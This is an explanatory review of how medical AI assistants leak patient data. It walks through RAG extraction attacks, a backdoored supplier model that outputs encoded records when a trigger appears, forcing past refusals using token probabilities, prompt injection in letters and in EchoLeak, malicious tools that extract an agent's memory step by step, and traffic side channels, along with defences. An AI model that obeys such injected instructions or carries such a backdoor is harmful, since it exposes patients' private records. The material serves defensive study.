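The researchers repeated part of the test on Chinese and Vietnamese medical text. On the Vietnamese collection, replies to DGEA scored 99 out of 100 for matching the wording of the retrieved records, while replies to IKEA scored 2. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers changed only the embedding model for these tests. If IKEA's questions were still in English, an English answer would share few words with a Vietnamese record, however much it revealed.

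### Is a particular record in the store?

An attacker who already has a copy of a record may only want to know whether the store contains it. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier attacks of this kind, called membership inference attacks, on RAG systems.

An attacker can test whether the assistant has a particular record by asking questions that only that record would answer and checking the answers. For example, someone with a copy of Halloran's referral letter could ask ten yes-or-no questions about its details. If an assistant without the record would guess each answer correctly half the time, it would get all ten right by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Testing 10,000 people this way would still produce about ten false matches, so the method suits an attacker interested in one person.

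The questions also have to be hard to answer from medical knowledge alone. The attacker can check this by asking a model that has no access to the stored records.

### A model compromised before the hospital installs it

An attacker who supplies the hospital's model can train it in advance to repeat the records it retrieves. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated supplier who fine-tunes a model on a mixture of normal examples and examples that contain a secret signal. The model learns to answer normally unless a question includes the signal. If the signal is present, the model writes out the retrieved records in a disguised form that the attacker can decode.

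After the hospital installs the model, the attacker uses the assistant like any other user and adds the signal to a question. The hospital's search software then retrieves the records and passes them to the model, so the supplier never needs access to the hospital's store.

Chen and colleagues built systems with three small models, each with about 3 billion weights, that retrieved three HealthCareMagic dialogues per question. The attack succeeded for 91% to 100% of questions, compared with 3% to 10% for ordinary prompt injection on the same systems. An attempt counted as successful if the recovered text overlapped substantially with the retrieved records, so some of the recovered text may have contained errors. The altered models answered normal medical questions about as well as the unaltered ones, so a hospital that tested only the quality of the answers would probably not detect the alteration.

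A filter that compares replies with the stored text did not detect the disguised records, although it completely stopped a similar attack that copied them openly. Further fine-tuning on clean examples hardly helped either, as the attack still succeeded for at least 89% of the medical questions.

The simulated supplier had a large advantage because its training data closely resembled the test data. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues and tested them on others from the same collection. A real supplier might not have notes that resemble the hospital's. The attacker would also need an account on the hospital's assistant, or an accomplice with one. But many hospitals use models or add-ons from outside suppliers, and at least one attacker has tried to distribute a harmful file as an AI model, in the malicious "privacy-filter" project. A hospital can reduce the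 risk by using suppliers it has reason to trust and checking that the files it installs match those the supplier published.

### Checking permissions before the search

The most reliable defence is to search only the records that the user is allowed to open. If a billing employee's account covers 20 of a clinic's 1,000 records, she cannot recover more than those 20, no matter how many questions she asks or how she words them. This holds even if the model is compromised, because the software never gives it the other 980.

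If the software applies the permissions before it searches, Halloran's record cannot affect the results. If it instead searches the whole store, picks the three best matches and then removes any that the user may not see, the employee would receive no forbidden text. But she might notice that a question about Halloran returns fewer results than one about an invented patient, and conclude that Halloran has a record there. Instructing the model to keep some records secret is a much weaker protection, since the model has already received the text and an attacker can try to get it to ignore the instruction.

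*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, distinguishes between exposure to outsiders and failures of internal access control, and notes that a leak can involve both. A hospital's permissions are often broad because a doctor may need any patient's record in an emergency. Someone who steals that doctor's password can search almost everything. The search store may also keep an old copy of the permissions after an employee changes jobs, and one patient's note may contain a relative's diagnosis. Access control would stop another patient from reading Halloran's record through a hospital chatbot, but it would not stop a curious employee who is allowed to open it, so the hospital also has to check who has looked at which records.

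### Screening questions and checking answers

Hospitals can also try to detect an attack from what the user asks or what the model writes. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on HealthCareMagic, and the table shows the results. Each percentage is the share of places for records in the prompts that were filled by a new record, counting only answered questions.

| Attack | No defence | Screening of questions | Check on answers |
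|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 41% | 0% | 4% |
| RAG-Thief | 29% | 0% | 36% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 19% | 0% | 8% |
| IKEA | 87% | 88% | 85% |

Screening stopped every attack that asked the model to repeat its prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on financial text, screening by a language model also reduced five of the six attacks to less than 1% and the sixth to 2%. But when the researchers disguised the request as part of a logic or programming task, the attacks recovered up to 60% of the possible records despite the screening, and up to 30% with a check on the answers as well.

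IKEA passes the screening because its questions are ordinary. Wang and colleagues' detector, which looked for suspicious sequences of questions, caught only 3% of IKEA's attacks when set to flag 1% of normal users, and 24% when set to flag 10%. A hospital could limit the number of questions per account, which would slow down anyone trying to copy the store, but it would not stop the nephew, who may need only one question.

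The check on answers blocks a reply if its wording is too close to the retrieved text. This could be a nuisance in a hospital, where a doctor may have a good reason to ask for the exact wording of a note. The check also misses short answers such as "Yes, she has porphyria", which shares almost no text with a two-page note but gives the nephew the diagnosis he wants.

For the same reason, summaries offer only limited protection. Qi and colleagues found that asking the model to summarise the records reduced copying from 99 to 13 out of 100 for DGEA on the Vietnamese text, but Lyu and colleagues found that summarising the records before the model received them did little against ALDEN. Whichever result is more typical, a good summary of Halloran's note will include her diagnosis.

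A strict similarity threshold stopped nearly all the attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests, but it also stopped the software from finding many of the records that legitimate users needed. A question that gives Halloran's name and medical history would closely match her note, so a threshold protects better against random probing than against someone who knows her.

### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

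*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes SAGE, which replaces the real records in the store with artificial ones that keep the useful content of the originals. An attacker who copies the store then gets only the artificial text.

SAGE was the most effective of the defences Qi and colleagues tested for limiting what the model reveals, but the replies still had an average similarity of 53 out of 100 to the stored text. They tested it only on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections because larger ones would take too long to rewrite. They estimated that processing HealthCareMagic would cost $217 and take more than ten days. A hospital could easily afford the cost, but the delay would be a problem if its notes changed every day.

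If doctors use the assistant to look up how similar cases usually develop, synthetic records may work well, and the hospital can then remove the real ones from the store altogether. But if a doctor asks for a particular patient's latest test result, a synthetic record is useless and possibly dangerous. An assistant that answers questions about individual patients has to retrieve their real records, so it needs access control whatever other protections the hospital uses.

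### How far HealthCareMagic resembles a hospital's store

Most of the medical results come from HealthCareMagic. Each record in this collection is a single exchange, usually about one complaint, and the records cover a wide range of people and conditions. A hospital, by contrast, may have hundreds of notes about one patient, with the same history copied from one to the next. A question about Halloran could then retrieve three versions of nearly the same text. The repetition would slow down an attacker who wanted to copy all the records, but it would give someone interested in Halloran more chances to get her diagnosis.

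The dialogues are also written in the language of patients asking for advice, so a question that sounds like a patient's matches them closely. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and standard phrases, so a stranger's questions might match them less well, but a member of staff would know how to write in that style.

The biggest difference is in which records each user can search. The simulated attackers in these experiments could reach every record in the store through one account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover the full range of access controls. Some hospital assistants may search only the chart of a patient the doctor has already selected, in which case even a perfect attack would return only that patient's notes. But if a hospital loaded all its notes into one store without keeping their access permissions, an attacker would have much the same access as in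 the experiments.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that models will often repeat retrieved records, but much weaker evidence of how many records an attacker could take from a hospital. They mostly score attacks by how many different records they collect, whereas a patient's relative or colleague needs a question that retrieves that patient's record and gets one fact from it. Researchers could measure this by giving an attacker a patient's name and a few known details, then counting how often the assistant reveals the correct diagnosis to an account that should not have access to it.

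## How do conversations, stored memory and connected tools leak patient information?

Access control can limit a hospital assistant's search to one patient's chart, but the notes it finds still go into the prompt. The assistant may then repeat them in its answer or its written reasoning, save them as memories, or send them to another program. An outsider who controls one of those programs may be able to obtain private information without a hospital account. In one experiment, a malicious tool recovered 80% of the medical dialogues in a simulated user's memory.

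### What the current prompt can give away

Chat models often refuse to repeat the instructions and records in their prompts, but the refusal may be only the most probable of several possible replies.

*Exploiting the Shadows* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack that uses this weakness. If the most probable first word of a reply is "Sorry", the model will probably refuse, but the sixth most probable word might begin a reply that copies the hidden documents. The attacker tries many possible first words, lets the model continue each one briefly, and keeps the replies that seem to be copying. When a reply stops copying, the attacker returns to that point and tries other words. A classifier finds the point from the token probabilities, which tend to be higher when a model copies than when it writes something new.

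The researchers put two short documents into each prompt, with invented email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers added. They also included examples of proper refusals as a defence. Asking for a named person's details in many different wordings got Llama 3 8B to reveal all three in 0.8% of cases, while the new attack did so in 53.3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the new attack raised the rate from 24.2% to 58.3%.

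Whole medical dialogues were harder to extract. With documents from HealthCareMagic, Llama 3 reproduced every sentence in 14.2% of cases, up from 0%, and GPT-3.5 did so in 2.5%, up from 1.7%.

These models are now old, and the attack can't be done through a chat window alone. The service must either show the probabilities of alternative tokens or let users block particular tokens, so that the attacker can block "Sorry" and ask again. Some developer services offer these options, but a hospital has little reason to give them to its assistant's users.

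### Personal details in written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps with hard problems, but the steps can contain private details. The user may see them, or the hospital may keep them in a log open to more people than the patient's chart is. A filter that checks only the final answer will miss private details in the steps.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, measured how often six models repeated personal details from their prompts despite a privacy policy meant to prevent this. They gave each model an invented detail, such as an email address, and then asked for it, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step. They ran 100 tests for each of 11 types of detail.

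On average, the models revealed the detail in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and 86.3% when told to reason. Llama 3.3's rate for email addresses rose from 1% to 100%. OpenAI's o3 leaked the least, but its average still rose from 16.8% to 63.7%.

The increase may not come entirely from the reasoning, because the step-by-step prompt also told the model to recall the earlier conversation and to put its answer in a fixed format. Either instruction could have made it more likely to comply. The researchers counted a leak if the detail appeared in either the reasoning or the final answer, so 86.3% is not the rate for reasoning text alone. The models were also returning details to the person who had supplied them, which would harm a patient only if somebody else could read the output or if the prompt contained another person's data.

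Allowing longer reasoning made little further difference for most models. The exception was o3, whose leakage rose from almost zero to 53% as the limit increased from 138 to 1,035 tokens. Short limits often cut off its replies.

Ahrend and colleagues also tested "gatekeepers", filters that check a model's output for personal details. The table shows the filters' average results. The weighted F1 score gives a credit card or social security number nine times the weight of a name.

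| Gatekeeper | Recall | F1, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, such as "@" for an email address | 0.414 | 0.632 |
| A simple classifier based on word frequencies | 0.321 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to judge the text | 0.492 | 0.682 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus, asked to judge the text | 0.848 | 0.741 |

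Claude Opus found the most leaks, while GLiNER2 seemed better at catching the most harmful ones, although the uncertainty ranges for their weighted scores overlap. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus scored 0.998 on output from Llama 3.3 but only 0.256 on output from DeepSeek-R1, where the fixed patterns did best with 0.637. A hospital would therefore have to retest its gatekeeper whenever it changed its assistant's model.

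The tests contained no health information, and these gatekeepers, like Privacy Filter, were not designed to catch a diagnosis.

### Instructions hidden in a letter

In the attacks described so far, the attacker types messages to the assistant. With prompt injection, the attacker can instead write a document that the assistant later reads.

Suppose a hospital's assistant summarises referral letters. An attacker sends a letter about an invented patient and includes instructions for the assistant to look up Ingrid Halloran and send her diagnosis to an outside address. When a doctor asks for a summary, the software puts the letter's full text into the prompt. The model may then follow the instructions in the letter as well as the doctor's request, and the doctor might see only an ordinary summary.

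*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data in this way. The table applies them to the hospital.

| Condition | Example | How the hospital could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The assistant can open any patient's chart | Let it open only the chart the doctor has selected |
| Exposure to outside text | It reads referral letters and patients' messages | Summarise these with a separate assistant that cannot open charts |
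| A way to send data out | It can send email or load web addresses | Block unknown addresses and have staff approve each message |

If any one of these is missing, the attacker cannot steal the data through the assistant, although hidden instructions could still do other harm, such as making a summary wrong. The route for sending data out is easy to overlook because it can be a web address rather than an email. If the assistant adds a diagnosis to the address of a link or picture on the attacker's website, the attacker receives the diagnosis when the user's software requests that address.

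A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files, met all three conditions. The security firm Aim Security called it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could steal data by sending one specially written email. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection detector and a safeguard that removed links, and the victim did not have to click anything.

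Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had released a fix by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Although Copilot is not a medical system, a hospital assistant that reads outside email and can open patient records would have the same combination of abilities. A personal assistant with connected medical records, such as Health in ChatGPT, might have it too, depending on what else the user has connected.

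### How an agent remembers

An agent with memory can leak information from conversations that ended long ago. Designs vary, but memory usually works like this:

1. During a conversation, the software keeps recent messages and tool replies in short-term memory, which goes into every prompt.
2. It saves some exchanges, or summaries of them, in long-term memory, usually with an embedding of each one.
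3. When new text arrives, from the user or from a tool, the software searches long-term memory for similar entries.
4. It adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model uses them to decide what to do next.

Long-term memory is much like the document store in a RAG system, except that its contents come from people using the system. A hospital can review the documents it loads into the store, but a doctor may create a new memory just by asking which drugs are safe for Halloran, a patient with porphyria.

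*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on EHRAgent, an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing and running code. EHRAgent saves past questions with the code that answered them. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar past questions and their code as examples. In the test, its memory held 200 questions based on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records.

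The attacker could message the agent and knew roughly what it was for. Each message asked for the earlier example questions and told the agent to return them in a form that fitted its normal work. With 30 messages, the attacker obtained 50 of the 200 questions. The agent retrieved four questions for each message and returned all four 83% of the time, so the attack was limited mainly by different messages retrieving the same questions.

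The search method greatly affected how many questions the attack recovered. EHRAgent looks for questions with similar spelling and length. When the researchers switched it to embeddings, which compare meaning, the same number of messages recovered only 20 or 27 questions, depending on the embedding model.

The attack worked because all users shared one memory. It recovered clinicians' questions, not patient records, but a question about a named patient's treatment can reveal the diagnosis. Giving each user a separate memory, as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the memory service Mem0 do, would have prevented users from retrieving each other's questions.

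Later uses of a conversation can still expose it, even when memories are kept separate. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on Clio, a system that analyses and summarises many users' chats together. Its targets were invented medical conversations.

### A tool that extracts its user's memory

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract memories even when each user's memories are stored separately. The attacker is the developer of a tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a weather service. The tool may work normally when the user installs it, since the developer can change its replies later from the tool's server. The developer cannot see the agent's model, instructions or memory, but can open an ordinary account and practise the attack there.

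The attack, called SPORE, exploits the fact that the agent searches its memory whenever a tool replies, and may include what it finds in its next request to the tool:

1. The user asks a question that needs the tool, and the agent calls it.
2. The tool's reply contains an instruction to call it again and include the material in the agent's context. This instruction stays in short-term memory.
3. The tool's next replies contain only a topic, such as a symptom. The agent retrieves memories about that topic and sends them to the tool, which uses them to choose another topic.
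4. Agent software usually stops after 5 to 20 tool calls. Before that happens, the tool sends text that will restart the process later and tells the agent to answer the user's question normally.

A long instruction made different questions retrieve much the same records, which limited the attacks on RAG systems. Sending the instruction separately from the topics avoids that problem here.

The restart text can stay in short-term memory, where the user's next question in the same conversation may trigger another round of extraction, even if the question has nothing to do with the tool. The agent can also save the text in long-term memory, disguised as part of a routine exchange about the user's plans. Weeks later, a harmless question about plans may retrieve the text and start the extraction again.

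Gao and colleagues filled a simulated victim's memory with 200 HealthCareMagic dialogues and ran the agent on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

| Questions that call the tool | Later questions that do not need it | Dialogues recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 80.0% |
| 1 | Unrelated questions in the same conversation | 14.0% |
| 5 | Unrelated questions in the same conversations | 25.0% |
| 20 | Unrelated questions in the same conversations | 47.0% |
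| 1 | 200 routine questions in new conversations | 76.5% |

The last row is the most worrying, because the user called the malicious tool only once. But the 200 later questions were about the same everyday subject as the text saved in memory. At five such questions a day, the user would take 40 days to ask them all and might remove the tool in that time. When the questions had little in common with the saved text, the attack recovered 42.0%.

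The user might also notice that something was wrong, because the agent properly answered only 67.5% of the questions in that test. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the agent properly answered 98% and still leaked 77.5% of the dialogues.

The 80% figure can't be compared directly with the 25% that MEXTRA recovered from EHRAgent, because the attacker in the first case controlled a tool, while MEXTRA's attacker shared a memory with the victims. When Gao and colleagues adapted MEXTRA's way of choosing topics to a malicious tool, it recovered 3% of the dialogues. The best of the older methods recovered 30%.

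The researchers also tested SPORE on agents they had built on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 for memory. It recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the same kind of test data. This is good evidence that the attack does not depend on one research system, but it does not show that anyone has used it on real patients.

A real user's memory would also differ from the test memory, which held conversations about 200 separate cases. Halloran's assistant might have saved her porphyria in dozens of entries. This repetition would make her memory harder to copy in full but her diagnosis easier to find, as with repeated notes in a search store. If she had signed in to the tool, its developer might also be able to link the diagnosis to her account.

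In Willison's terms, a malicious tool supplies both the outside text and the way to send data out, so the only other thing an attack needs is private data in the agent's memory. Telling the agent not to send private data to tools reduced SPORE's result from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having another model check the tool's replies for hidden instructions reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend that the software instead limit which memories each tool can receive, so that a weather service, for example, might get only the user's town. They did not test this, but it should work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, if the software enforces the limit and the developer has sorted the memories correctly.

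### What an eavesdropper can infer from encrypted traffic

Someone who watches the network may learn what a conversation is about without breaking its encryption. This could be an internet provider, a government or another person on the same Wi-Fi. Chat services usually send a reply a few words at a time, so that the user can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size of each message almost unchanged:

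$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + \text{a constant}$$

The sizes and the gaps between messages form a pattern, and replies about the same topic tend to have similar patterns.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether encrypted replies from language models reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 language models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines PPV and recall.

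They also projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, the attack would catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with a PPV of 100% for 17 models. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, gives a range of 5% to 50% because eight of the models still had a projected PPV of 100% when the attack caught 50% of the target conversations.

These projections are less certain than they appear. For several other models, the projected PPV at a recall of 50% was exactly 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce. The test set was therefore probably about that size. Finding no false alarms in 2,340 conversations is compatible with a true rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, an eavesdropper who watched 10,000 unrelated conversations would get 10 false alarms, and with a recall of 20%,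 only about 2% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projections.

An eavesdropper using Whisper Leak must choose a topic in advance and train a classifier for it, and can then learn only that a conversation probably matches that topic. The method cannot recover Halloran's test results or patient number. But the network may show whose device is sending the questions, and for someone with a rare disease, the topic itself may be what they want to keep private. Whisper Leak did not test a medical topic, so it is unclear how well a classifier could distinguish porphyria from other illnesses. That would probably be harder than distinguishing money laundering from a random mixture of subjects.

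OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all before the researchers published. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add a random amount of extra text to each message to disguise its size. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

In a test on Microsoft's service, the extra text reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. That judgment is more reasonable than the small drop suggests, because even a slightly lower score can mean many more false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, a model with a score of 93.4% was set to catch 10% of conversations on the topic, and a projected 2.3% of the conversations it flagged would actually be on that topic. Better classifiers could make the attack more practical, since it improved when the researchers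 gave it more training data.

Providers can also send several tokens together or add fake messages, which doubled or tripled the traffic in the researchers' tests. Neither removed the pattern completely. If a hospital does not need replies to appear word by word, its assistant can send each reply whole, which leaves an eavesdropper much less to analyse.

Other attacks on encrypted traffic can reveal more than a topic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 attack that inferred each token's length from message sizes and used a language model to guess the words. It reconstructed 27% of an assistant's replies and identified the topic of 53%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes a newer method, NetEcho, that reconstructs both prompts and replies. If a reply quotes Halloran's chart, such an attack might recover part of it, though a guessed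 sentence of the right length could easily contain the wrong diagnosis. The random extra text was originally a defence against the 2024 attack and makes token lengths much harder to infer.

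## What protects private training data, and what does it cost?

The best time to protect training data is before or during training, because a hospital cannot reliably delete a note from a model's weights without retraining the model. By contrast, it can delete a note from its search store in seconds. Measures taken after training can make a leak less likely, but they depend on the hospital knowing what the model has memorised or who can use it.

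### Training on synthetic or public text

A model trained only on public text cannot leak Ingrid Halloran's hospital note, but it can still leak personal details in that text, as GPT-J did with the Enron emails. It also may not learn the abbreviations and habits of the hospital's staff.

Developers use synthetic notes to try to keep some of that local knowledge. They train a generator on real notes, then train the final model on the notes it writes. But the generator may memorise real notes and copy them into the synthetic ones, so it needs protection too.

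Dufour and Duncan protected their generator with differential privacy and used it to write 44,778 discharge summaries. A model trained on these summaries to assign diagnosis codes had an F1 score of about 0.22, compared with 0.52 for a model trained on real summaries without protection. The privacy protection caused only some of this loss, since models trained directly on real summaries with the same protection scored up to 0.30. They conclude that the artificial text lacked the variety of real notes.

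### Replacing names before training

De-identifying notes before training seems to reduce accuracy much less. Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling*, cite several studies in which models remained about as useful when trained on pseudonymised text, which has substitutes for names and other identifiers. The model can't leak names that were removed from its training data, but de-identification software will miss some, and it will usually leave in details such as a patient's beekeeping or porphyria, as Safe Harbor allows.

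Vakili and Dalianis tested whether a membership inference attack could be used to detect the benefit of replacing names in training data. They used a version of BERT that Lehman and colleagues had trained on hospital notes with invented names, and took 236,114 sentences that contained a name. They copied these sentences with different names and treated the copy as the original, identifiable text. The model had never seen the new names, as if the hospital had replaced them before training.

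The attack compared how well this model and a reference model predicted each sentence. Its AUROC was 0.882 for the exact training sentences and 0.865 for a copy of those sentences with different names. The attack evidently relied on the rest of each sentence, so it could not measure how much safer the names were.

This result also suggests that someone with a copy of Halloran's original note might be able to tell that the hospital had trained on it, even if the hospital had first replaced her name with a pseudonym. In the balanced test on the renamed copy, 99% of the sentences the attack flagged were training data. If only one in a hundred sentences had been training data, that share would have been about 50%.

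### Training without predicting identifiers

The experiment on German discharge letters suggested that language models may mainly memorise the words they learn to predict. Boutet and Magnana (2025) propose a defence based on this idea in *Anonymization by Design of Language Modeling*.

Their software lists words that the model should not learn to predict. A name detector finds direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and the software adds every word that appears in only one patient's notes. The model can still use the listed words as context. For BERT, the software never hides a listed word for the model to predict. For GPT-2, it leaves listed words out of the error calculation that adjusts the weights.

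The French researchers tested this on English discharge summaries and on notes from hospitals in Lyon. Their privacy score has a maximum of 1 and falls as a model predicts more of the listed words. With ordinary training, BERT's score fell from 0.87 after four passes through the notes to 0.66 after 64, while the new method kept it at about 0.98. GPT-2's score fell to about 0.80 when the researchers protected only the direct identifiers, because the model kept learning words that were unique to one patient.

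Models trained this way predicted the remaining words better than models trained on text with the identifiers blanked out, probably because they had more context. Both kinds of model were about equally accurate at classifying whether patients smoked.

That test may not show the full loss of usefulness. About 60% of the different words in the notes appeared in only one patient's records, although they made up less than 3% of the text. In the English notes, the largest group of these words was names of chemicals, presumably including many drugs. If Halloran were the hospital's only patient with porphyria, the model would never learn to predict the word "porphyria". This would protect her but make the model less useful for rare diseases.

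The method also considers each word separately. If "beekeeper" and "porphyria" each appear in other patients' notes, neither word is on the list, even though only Halloran's note contains both. The researchers tested whether the models predicted listed words, but did not try to extract whole passages or run a membership inference attack on the finished models. Since the attack in Stockholm worked without the right names, it might well work on these models too.

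### Removing repeated text

Deduplication means removing repeated documents or passages from the training data. It should help, because repetition makes memorisation more likely, as it did with the Enron addresses.

Hospital staff often paste an old paragraph into a new note, so removing identical documents would do little. The software would have to compare passages instead. If Halloran's history appeared in six notes and the model trained on each note three times, removing the copies would cut its exposure to that history from 18 times to 3. The main drawback is that the later notes would lose some context.

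Deduplication cannot protect a detail that appears only once, as most of the revealing passages in the family-practice experiment did. It is also unclear how much deduplication would help with medical text. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) removed duplicate radiology reports but did not train a comparison model on the data with duplicates left in.

### What differential privacy guarantees

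Differential privacy does not require anyone to identify which words are private. Suppose a developer could train a model on a dataset $D$, or on a dataset $D'$ that is identical except that one record is missing. Training involves some randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible models,

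$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. With an epsilon of 0.1, one record can multiply a probability by at most about 1.1. The limit rises to about 7.4 with an epsilon of 2 and about 22,000 with an epsilon of 10.

If we ignore delta, epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the nephew thinks there is a 1% chance that a model's training data included his aunt's note. With an epsilon of 2, examining the model could raise that to at most 7%, however clever his attack. With an epsilon of 10, the limit is 99.6%, although a real attack might achieve much less.

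Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for results that break the epsilon limit. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Dufour and Duncan trained on 44,778 notes with a delta of 0.00001. A method that published each note in full with that probability would satisfy the definition and publish 0.45 notes on average. Their training method does not fail this way, but a smaller delta would provide a stronger guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest one divided by the square of the number of records, which is about two in a billion for their 20,883 chest X-ray reports.

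To provide differential privacy, the software calculates how each record would change the model's weights at every training step. It shrinks any change above a fixed limit, so that one unusual note cannot have a large effect, and then adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn patterns that many patients share, so differential privacy does not stop it from inferring a likely diagnosis from symptoms.

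### One note or one patient

The guarantee covers one record, and a patient may have many. The family-practice collection had about 14 notes per patient. If a developer trained a model on it with an epsilon of 2 per note, removing one patient would mean removing about 14 notes. Each removal could change a probability by a factor of $e^2$, so the limit for the whole patient would be

$$(e^{2})^{14} = e^{28} \approx 1.4 \text{ trillion}$$

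For a patient with 14 notes, an epsilon of 2 per note can weaken to as much as 28 per patient, which is too high to be a useful limit. Delta also grows. If it starts at 0.00001, the general rule for groups of records gives a delta above 1 for 14 notes, so the rule provides no privacy guarantee.

This is a worst-case bound, and the real leak could be much smaller. But the guarantee is weaker for patients with more notes, who are often the sickest. A developer can give every patient the same guarantee by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, though this usually requires more noise for the same epsilon.

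A hospital should ask whether an epsilon applies to a single record or to all of a patient's records. Dufour and Duncan counted each discharge summary separately, so their stated epsilon overstates the protection for a patient with several admissions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues merged each patient's chest X-ray reports, so each of their records represents roughly one patient.

### The loss of accuracy

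Differential privacy reduces performance much more on some tasks than on others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained small BERT-type models to read chest X-ray reports and mark which of 14 labels applied, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Their method adjusted only a small set of added weights. Its best F1 score was 0.89 with an epsilon of 10, compared with 0.90 without differential privacy. Ordinary training of all the weights scored about 0.96. Accuracy fell as the researchers lowered epsilon to 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

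The loss was larger for CT scan reports, which are longer and more complex. The 2025 version of *Learning to Diagnose Privately* gives a score of 0.59 under what it calls moderate privacy and 0.78 for the same training method without privacy protection.

The chest X-ray result is encouraging but calls for some caution. The reference answers came from another language model, and the score gave credit for correctly marking a condition as absent, which is easy when most conditions are rare. An epsilon of 10 is also a weak privacy guarantee, and the 2026 paper calls it "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. The paper's formula for the noise does not include the number of training steps, although each step weakens the guarantee. A hospital would need to check this calculation before relying on the stated epsilon.

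Dufour and Duncan's task was harder, with 50 possible diagnosis codes and long discharge summaries. The table shows F1 scores for two ways of training the same small model.

| Epsilon | Trained directly on real notes | Trained through larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.304 | 0.330 |
| No differential privacy | 0.521 | Not tested |

For the last column, the researchers trained two larger models with differential privacy. One wrote synthetic notes, the other scored the possible codes for each note, and the small model learned from the notes and scores. This took 38 to 49 hours, compared with 5 to 10 for training the small model directly with differential privacy and 3 without it. Even the best of these models would be a poor replacement for the unprotected one. A similar loss of performance in a redaction model would expose other patients, as it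 did with AnonCAT.

Both studies used fairly weak attacks. Dufour and Duncan's membership inference attack had an AUROC of 0.565 without differential privacy and between 0.485 and 0.512 with it. Because the attack barely worked even on the unprotected model, it cannot show whether an epsilon of 2 is safer than one of 6.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how closely the models' completions of reports resembled the originals. Without differential privacy, a version of GPT-2 reproduced a patient's exact measurement of 24 × 17 mm. In a separate test on BERT, completions resembled the originals less as epsilon decreased, but the added noise could also have made BERT worse at completing any report. The researchers say they still need to test resistance to membership inference and other attacks.

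### Editing out what a model has memorised

A developer who discovers a leak after training may be able to change the model so that it no longer produces that detail. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) first attack a model to find the details it leaks. For each detail, they estimate how much each layer contributes to the answer. They then calculate a change to the layers' weights that makes the model write a dummy value instead, such as "mail@domain.com".

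They tested this on GPT-J and two smaller models, using email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from the training data. They based every edit on the 200 tokens before the private detail, then attacked the edited models with 50, 100 or 200 tokens. The table shows how many email addresses GPT-J leaked before and after editing. GRACE is an older method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects the output of one layer when it recognises a prompt.

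| Length of the attacker's prompt | Before editing | After Private Memorization Editing | After GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 313 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 1 | 386 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 7 |

Editing all three types of detail together cut the leaks across the three prompt lengths from 2,179 to 5. The paper gives the starting total as 2,655, apparently because it counts 476 email leaks twice. Successful attacks that used only a person's name or similar identifier fell from 114 to none. GPT-J did about as well as before on most general language tests, so the edits seem to have reduced its accuracy only slightly.

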